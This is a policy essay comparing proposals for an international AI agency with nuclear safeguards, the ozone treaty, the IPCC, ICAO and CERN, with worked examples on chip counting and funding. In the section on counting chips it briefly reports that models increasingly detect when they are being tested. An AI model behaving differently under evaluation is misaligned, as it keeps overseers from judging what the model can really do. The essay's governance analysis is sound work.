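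Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. The treaty does not require those five powers to accept the same safeguards.

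This makes the bargain awkward to copy for AI. Many countries might accept inspection in return for reliable access to advanced chips and frontier models, which they currently get at the discretion of a few governments and companies. But the United States and China already have the technology, so the offer would give them no reason to accept inspectors. An agency that followed the nuclear precedent exactly could inspect every country except the two where nearly all frontier developers are based.

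### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards begin when a state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Operators record everything that enters and leaves each site, and inspectors compare those records with their own measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. If this information is not enough, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection. Its 35-member Board of Governors can refer a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

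If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors find only 101 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. The shortfall is therefore serious whatever explanation the state offers. The IAEA's threshold is a specific amount, whereas many companies' AI safety frameworks leave the meaning of "severe" open to debate.

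Even nuclear material cannot be measured exactly. If a large plant processes 2,000 kg a year and its instruments are accurate to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore need the seals, cameras and frequent checks as well as the accounts.

### What Iraq concealed

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA inspect its declared material. It was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

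*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a distinction in the IAEA's work that explains this failure. Inspectors must check that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is where the state says it is, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq mainly checked for correctness and had little power to look for undeclared sites.

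The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states report more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of secret enrichment. But each state decides whether to sign. Murphy (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* that a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not require the protocol, although Grossi said that something close to it on some points was in preparation.

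Inspectors measured a dangerous stockpile in Iran but later lost access to it. In 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran was rapidly producing uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and the United States put the total at more than 400 kg. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. Inspectors left the country, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and UN sanctions returned in September, as Hiroshima Prefecture's survey of nuclear policy (2026) recounts. A year after the bombing, Iran had still not told the IAEA what had happened to the uranium, according to Geo News (2026).

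The wider record is better than these cases suggest. Just Security notes that India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but only North Korea did so in violation of it. The IAEA can claim part of the credit, along with the major powers, which controlled the technology and responded together to states seeking nuclear weapons.

### Who wants an IAEA for AI

At the New Delhi summit, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a body modelled on the IAEA (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*). Three months later, OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

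Other proposals use the same comparison for very different institutions. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, proposes an International AI Agency that would support common testing standards and help governments share information about risks, but would not license every model. It would resemble a merger of the Network and the UN's Scientific Panel more than a nuclear inspectorate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as precedents for enforceable limits on computing power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, goes furthest and would halt work towards superintelligence. The phrase "an IAEA for AI" is therefore vague unless its supporters explain what the agency would inspect and what it could forbid.

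Many researchers who draw on the IAEA are wary of copying it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that most analyses stress the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the differences between nuclear technology and AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends the model, pointing out that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA and that its safeguards grew from modest beginnings. These points are a good answer to the charge that the agency has failed, but they don't establish whether inspectors could find anything comparable to measure in AI.

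### Counting chips instead of plutonium

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the most serious objection. An inspector can weigh plutonium or count centrifuges without being able to build a bomb, but no equivalent method exists for measuring what an AI model can do. Testing a capable model may require evaluators with comparable abilities, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

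Supporters reply that inspectors could count the hardware. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that need a great deal of electricity. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage imagines an agency that tracks the supply of chips, knows where the largest data centres are and can inspect them. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one for possible use on AI.

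| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | State lists material and sites | State lists chips and data centres | Finding undeclared sites |
| Accounting | Kilograms received, used and shipped | Chips bought, installed, resold and scrapped | Tracking resale and smuggling |
| Inspection | Measurements, seals, cameras and samples | Site visits, serial numbers and power use | Learning what the chips computed |
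| Referral | Board of Governors, then Security Council | No agreed body | American and Chinese vetoes in the Council |

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 3,200 chips running for 90 days would reach 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold used under the EU's AI Act. Inspectors could treat 3,200 chips as a "significant quantity" of computing, and any undeclared group of that size as a serious discrepancy.

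This number would fall over time, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, about 400 chips would be enough after three years. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting smaller sites, many with ordinary commercial uses.

Chips are also harder to trace than nuclear material. Border guards can detect radioactive material with passive sensors, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. A chip count gives only the maximum that a country could have trained. To find out what it did train, inspectors would need access to records or monitoring devices on the chips. Once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights to another country without moving any hardware. Chip counts are therefore most useful for spotting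 large new training runs, and much less useful for controlling existing models.

### Private companies, speed and agreement

International inspectors can examine privately owned facilities. Companies own many nuclear facilities and much of the material in them, and the IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which then require the companies to admit inspectors. Governments could do the same for AI. However, an inspector with access to a frontier model's weights could steal the model by copying them onto a few storage drives, so companies would have good reason to resist close examination.

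Speed is a bigger problem. The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to adopt the Additional Protocol, and the 2005 amendment on nuclear security took eleven years to enter into force. AI capabilities change within months, so a rule that took that long would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. An AI agency could start small, as the IAEA did, but its technical staff would need the power to change thresholds without requiring every member to ratify a new text.

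Governments also agreed more about the danger in 1957 than they do now. Everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas experts still dispute how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm, and the United States rejects global governance of the technology. But rival governments can still agree on a danger. Sethi notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

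Later arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better precedent for the United States and China than the IAEA. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and checked that no truck left with a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Each side accepted inspection because the other did too, so they needed neither an offer of technology nor a worldwide agency. American and Chinese inspectors could similarly watch the gates of each other's chip factories and largest data centres, but they would not see a model being sent out by cable.

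## Comparison with bodies for ozone, climate, aviation and physics

Several international bodies work with far fewer inspectors than the IAEA, or with none. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments set binding limits on gases that damage the ozone layer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments scientific advice, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical rules for flying, and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets governments share expensive research facilities. Governments have attempted all four kinds of work on AI, mostly through voluntary promises.

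### Limits on ozone-damaging gases

In the early 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments first promised, in the Vienna Convention of 1985, to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange but accepted no limits, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They agreed to binding limits in Montreal in September 1987, and these entered into force in January 1989.

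Even those limits at first required wealthy countries only to halve their CFC consumption by the late 1990s. In 1990 these countries agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. As amended, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits their consumption to its 1986 level from mid-1989, a quarter of that level from 1994, and zero from 1996, except for uses that the members agree are essential.

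The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. Each gas has a weight that reflects how much ozone it destroys, so ten tonnes of a gas with a weight of 1 count the same as 100 tonnes of a gas with a weight of 0.1. The limits apply to the weighted total for a group of gases, so a country can start with whichever gas in the group is cheapest to replace.

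Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed gas without asking every parliament to ratify the change. They base these "adjustments" on assessments by expert panels, which review the science, the technology and the costs. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. They have always found consensus. The head of the treaty's secretariat said in July 2026 that a vote on a committee's membership would have been the first under the protocol. Adding a new gas is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 members had ratified the latest one, the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

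Adjustments would suit AI, where any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. But even an adjustment takes about a year, long enough for AI capabilities to change a great deal. Members must receive a proposal six months before the meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after they receive notice of it.

### Why countries joined the ozone treaty

Trade restrictions gave countries a strong reason to join. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those products from outsiders. An outsider could keep trading only if the members found that it obeyed the limits and reported its data, so it gained little by staying out.

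Suppose a country would save $10 million a year by ignoring the limits but earns $40 million a year from exporting refrigerators. If members buy a tenth of those refrigerators, the country loses $4 million by staying out, but still gains $6 million overall. Once members buy more than a quarter, it is better off joining. Each new member makes the treaty more attractive to the remaining outsiders, so it helps if large markets join early.

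Firms that face strict rules at home often lobby for their foreign rivals to face the same ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites this as a likely reason American industry supported the Montreal Protocol. Frontier AI developers in California and New York now have some legal duties that many foreign competitors do not, so they could come to want international rules too.

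Developing countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and would have found it costly to change. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main gases per person each year received ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol. In 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the additional costs of switching to other gases and equipment. A developing country that cannot meet a limit because it has not received enough money or technology can notify the secretariat. Members cannot begin proceedings against it for non-compliance until they have considered its case.

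Funding is therefore part of the bargain, although members still argue over the amount. They replenish the fund every three years. For 2027–2029, the treaty's technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 41–57% of the estimate and well below the nearly $1 billion agreed in 2023. Donors dispute the size of that gap. In July, Australia and the United States argued that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and several governments wanted estimates based on actual consumption instead of the maximum each country was allowed.

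The ozone fund is still a much firmer arrangement than the Africa AI Fund announced in Kigali. It has contributors, a regular funding cycle and a panel that estimates costs in enough detail for governments to dispute them.

### What the limits achieved

The world has phased out nearly 100 ozone-depleting gases by nearly 100%, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close only around 2066. Still, the 2025 hole would have been more than a million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been the same as 25 years earlier, a scientist said in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

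The treaty caused only part of the decline. Consumers had begun to boycott CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and some governments had introduced controls before 1987. But boycotts in wealthy countries would hardly have ended CFC production in China or India, and the repeated tightening of the schedule suggests the treaty made a large difference.

Members rely mainly on one another's reports, but scientists can also compare reported emissions with measurements of the atmosphere. Such comparisons showed that emissions of one by-product, HFC-23, were higher than countries had declared. Members rarely punish one another. In November 2025, they suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, stopping all trade with North Korea in one group of gases.

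The available substitutes made all of this much easier. Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and later with HFCs, which do none. Refrigerators worked with any of these gases, so consumers gave up very little. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires wealthy countries to cut them to 15% of a baseline by 2036. Worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

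A frontier AI company that gives up its most capable model has no equally capable but safer substitute to sell. The comparison with the ozone treaty works better for narrow limits. A developer might remove a model's ability to help with biological weapons and still sell nearly the same product to nearly all its customers. The ban on using AI to develop such weapons that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council would therefore resemble the ozone treaty more than a general limit on capabilities would.

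A narrower scope would also be easier to define. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clear scope, and use this to argue that the summits should concentrate on advanced AI. But a chemist can test whether a cylinder contains a listed gas, while the summits' definitions of frontier AI allow no such test. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to quantify, but it doesn't measure the harm the model could do. Scientists can also detect banned gases in the atmosphere, but they have no equivalent way to detect a secret training run.

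### Scientific advice from the IPCC

The IPCC assesses published research on climate change and does no experiments of its own. Governments nominate scientists, and the panel's elected leadership chooses authors from among them. The authors write several drafts and respond to comments from other experts and from governments. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

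Government delegates then meet the scientists to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. A delegate can ask for different wording, but every change must be consistent with the full report. For example, if the report gave a range of 2 to 4 degrees for future warming, a government could argue about whether the summary should mention that range in its first sentence, but could not have it changed to 1 to 3 degrees.

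States join the IPCC easily because it only requires them to take part. It aims to be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy, and its findings don't oblige any government to cut emissions. Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science in a later negotiation, because it has already agreed to every sentence. The process is slow, and the IPCC published the final reports of its last two assessment cycles more than eight years apart, in 2014 and 2023.

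Ho and colleagues proposed a similar Commission on Frontier AI in 2023 but doubted that it could build a consensus. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and experts disagreed even about whether it could cause human extinction. If governments nominated the members, politics could also do more damage than in climate science, because there was no established field of research to limit its influence. They suggested that smaller, less formal panels might respond faster. They also recommended that the commission hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage the studies it needed to assess.

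Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, has since helped lead both AI science reports. They have settled part of the question by showing that experts can produce broad assessments of AI within months, as long as governments do not have to approve each line. The warning about politics was also justified, since the United States has withheld its support from both reports.

If governments had approved the text line by line, the United States might have accepted it, but the text would probably have been weaker, and American delegates could have delayed it for months. For AI, a long delay would do more harm than a missing endorsement. Governments could instead approve a few basic findings every two or three years while scientists continue to publish on their own schedule. The reports would have less authority than the IPCC's but would stay reasonably current.

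Better procedures would not solve the shortage of evidence. Climate scientists can use temperature records and satellite data that no company owns, but many of the most important facts about frontier models come from developers' own tests. The AI reports also do not feed into any negotiation. The ozone panels' assessments go to a meeting that can change legal limits, and the IPCC's go to governments already negotiating under a climate treaty. The nearest equivalent for AI, the Global Dialogue, cannot set limits.

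### How aviation rules reach each airline

ICAO is a UN agency with 193 member states, founded under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its technical panels, which draw on industry experts, write minimum standards for subjects such as pilots' licences and the condition of aircraft. Governments write the standards into national law, and their own regulators, not ICAO, license airlines and crews. A state that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference so that other countries know.

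The Frontier AI Safety Commitments similarly require companies to publish their reasons if they change their approach. In aviation, however, outsiders check the rules and can respond to the results. ICAO audits governments' safety systems, including their laws, licensing and ability to fix problems, and publishes its findings. If auditors find that a government may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly, they can identify a "Significant Safety Concern".

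ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its members can. The US Federal Aviation Administration investigates whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can ban airlines from those that don't from operating in the United States. The European Union and China have related rules. China, for example, recognises a foreign pilot's licence only if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Governments can also act after an accident. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a Russian charter plane crashed in the Sinai desert.

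These threats work because a ban usually hurts the excluded country much more than the country that imposes it. An airline that cannot land in New York loses business, while most of its passengers can switch to another airline. States also have their own reasons to take part, since common rules make international flights possible and every government wants foreign aircraft flying over its cities to be safe.

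### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and his colleagues used aviation as a model for an International AI Organization. Its members would agree on minimum safety standards, and each country's regulator would apply them to the developers in its territory. The organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

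The authors, who include two Microsoft employees, see several advantages over an agency with its own inspectors. National regulators would examine the companies, so a government with frontier developers would not have to give foreign inspectors access to their models. Countries with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The authors also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that assesses whether a country's laws work in practice as well as whether they exist. Without such a check, a government could copy a good AI law and never enforce it.

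Enforcement is normally a problem for such a scheme, because every member would prefer others to bear the cost of refusing cheap imports. The proposal would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would lose its own certificate and, with it, access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that treaties with trade measures were much more likely than others to have their intended economic and social effects.

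AI products are much harder to stop at a border than aircraft. Airport staff can see which airline a plane belongs to, but a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote part of a program or helped design a machine. Anyone can also download a model and run it without anything passing through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and expect governments would have to develop their trade rules further.

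The larger problem is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a country that barred their products would deprive its own companies of the best models. Passengers can switch from an unsafe airline to a safer one, but the leading models have few good replacements, so a small country's threat to bar them would not be believable. The European Union might be able to make such a threat, because its market is large enough that most developers would accept the AI Act's conditions. But that law applies to companies and does not cover how well their home governments regulate them.

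Ho and colleagues, who also considered a body like ICAO, raised two more difficulties. The first is that international standards usually take a long time to write, so urgent risks might need a smaller group of frontier states at first. The second is that it is hard to decide which systems to cover, because billions of people already use AI and frontier models soon become widely available. By contrast, aircraft change slowly enough for a standard to stay useful for years.

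Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for their proposed organisation and agree on its structure within six months. None of the four summit declarations includes such a plan. Neither the ITU nor the Network of national institutes audits governments' oversight of AI, and no country makes access to its market depend on such an audit. As a first step, a few governments could publish where their practice differs from the Network's guidance, as they do with ICAO's standards. This would take little effort and would not require American agreement.

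### Shared research at CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN under a treaty that entered into force in 1954. After the Second World War, none of them could easily afford to compete alone with American physics laboratories. Each member pays a share of the budget based on its national income and has one vote on the governing council. Scientists from many countries share its particle accelerators. The treaty bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

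This arrangement addresses the free-riding that is common with digital public goods. Suppose three countries with national incomes of $6 trillion, $3 trillion and $1 trillion want a research centre that costs $100 million a year. Under CERN's principle, they would pay $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. Each would pay less than if it funded the centre alone, with the largest saving $40 million a year and the smallest $90 million. Because a treaty would require these payments, a country that left the next year's costs to the others would be breaking a legal obligation.

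The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them large amounts of computing power to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. The economic case is similar to CERN's. Safety research benefits everyone, so companies may spend too little on it, and computing is expensive enough that most governments would gain from sharing it.

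Unlike physicists studying particles, however, researchers at an AI safety centre would need companies to give them access to frontier models. A researcher with full access could copy the weights or learn how to build a rival model. Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers can develop many tests by sending questions to a model through the company's servers. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but can often use an older, less sensitive model.

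Another objection is that the centre might draw scarce experts away from the companies where they can do the most good. Safety researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people building it. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, propose letting company researchers hold a second post at the centre. That would help with expertise, but the centre would need clear conflict-of-interest rules before it published anything about those companies' models.

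### A shared evaluation centre

A more recent proposal by Singh and colleagues gives the idea a narrower purpose. They want Switzerland to use the Geneva summit to start discussions on a "CERN-like institution" for independent audits of AI models. Evaluations are expensive, and the ability to carry them out is mostly limited to large technology companies and a few government institutes. A shared centre would give developing countries and start-ups access to the same tools. Singh and colleagues think this is more realistic than a global watchdog, in which the leading AI countries have shown little interest.

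Switzerland is well placed to raise the subject because it hosts CERN and its delegate for the summit is CERN's former head. But the comparison with CERN applies only to how members would fund and share the centre. CERN's physicists study nature and have no reason to favour one result, whereas a company can lose customers because of an audit. An AI centre would therefore need more protection from its members and from the companies it tested than CERN has needed.

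It could begin with models whose weights anyone can download, as the national institutes did in their multilingual test. Kenya or another member with little computing power could then design and run an entire test. It could also repeat the tests whenever a new model appeared, which the Network's occasional exercises do not allow.

The hardest step would be extending the work to closed models. Members could require developers to submit these models before selling to governments, since public contracts are easier to control than a whole market. This would combine CERN's method of funding with pressure similar to aviation's. Without the requirement, the centre would depend on companies inviting it, and a developer with a worrying model would have the least reason to do so.

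A centre of this kind also needs money that lasts beyond its launch. Even the ozone treaty's secretariat warned in July 2026 that its cash reserves would fall below the required level by 2031 if nothing changed. Scaling contributions to income would be a good start, but members would have to agree on the formula and the first several years of funding before announcing the centre at a summit.

| Body | Function | Incentive to comply | Means of checking | Nearest counterpart in AI |
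|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Binding limits on harmful gases | Trade with members, substitutes, and money for developing countries | National reports and atmospheric measurements | Company thresholds in safety frameworks, with no shared limits |
| IPCC | Scientific advice | Influence over the summary; no duty to act on it | Expert and government review | International AI Safety Report and UN Scientific Panel |
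| ICAO | Technical rules for civil aviation | Access for airlines to foreign airports | Notified differences and published audits of governments | ITU standards and the Network's testing guidance, with no audits |
| CERN | Pooled research | Use of facilities too costly for one state | Open results that other scientists can examine | Joint tests by the Network; a shared evaluation centre is only a proposal |
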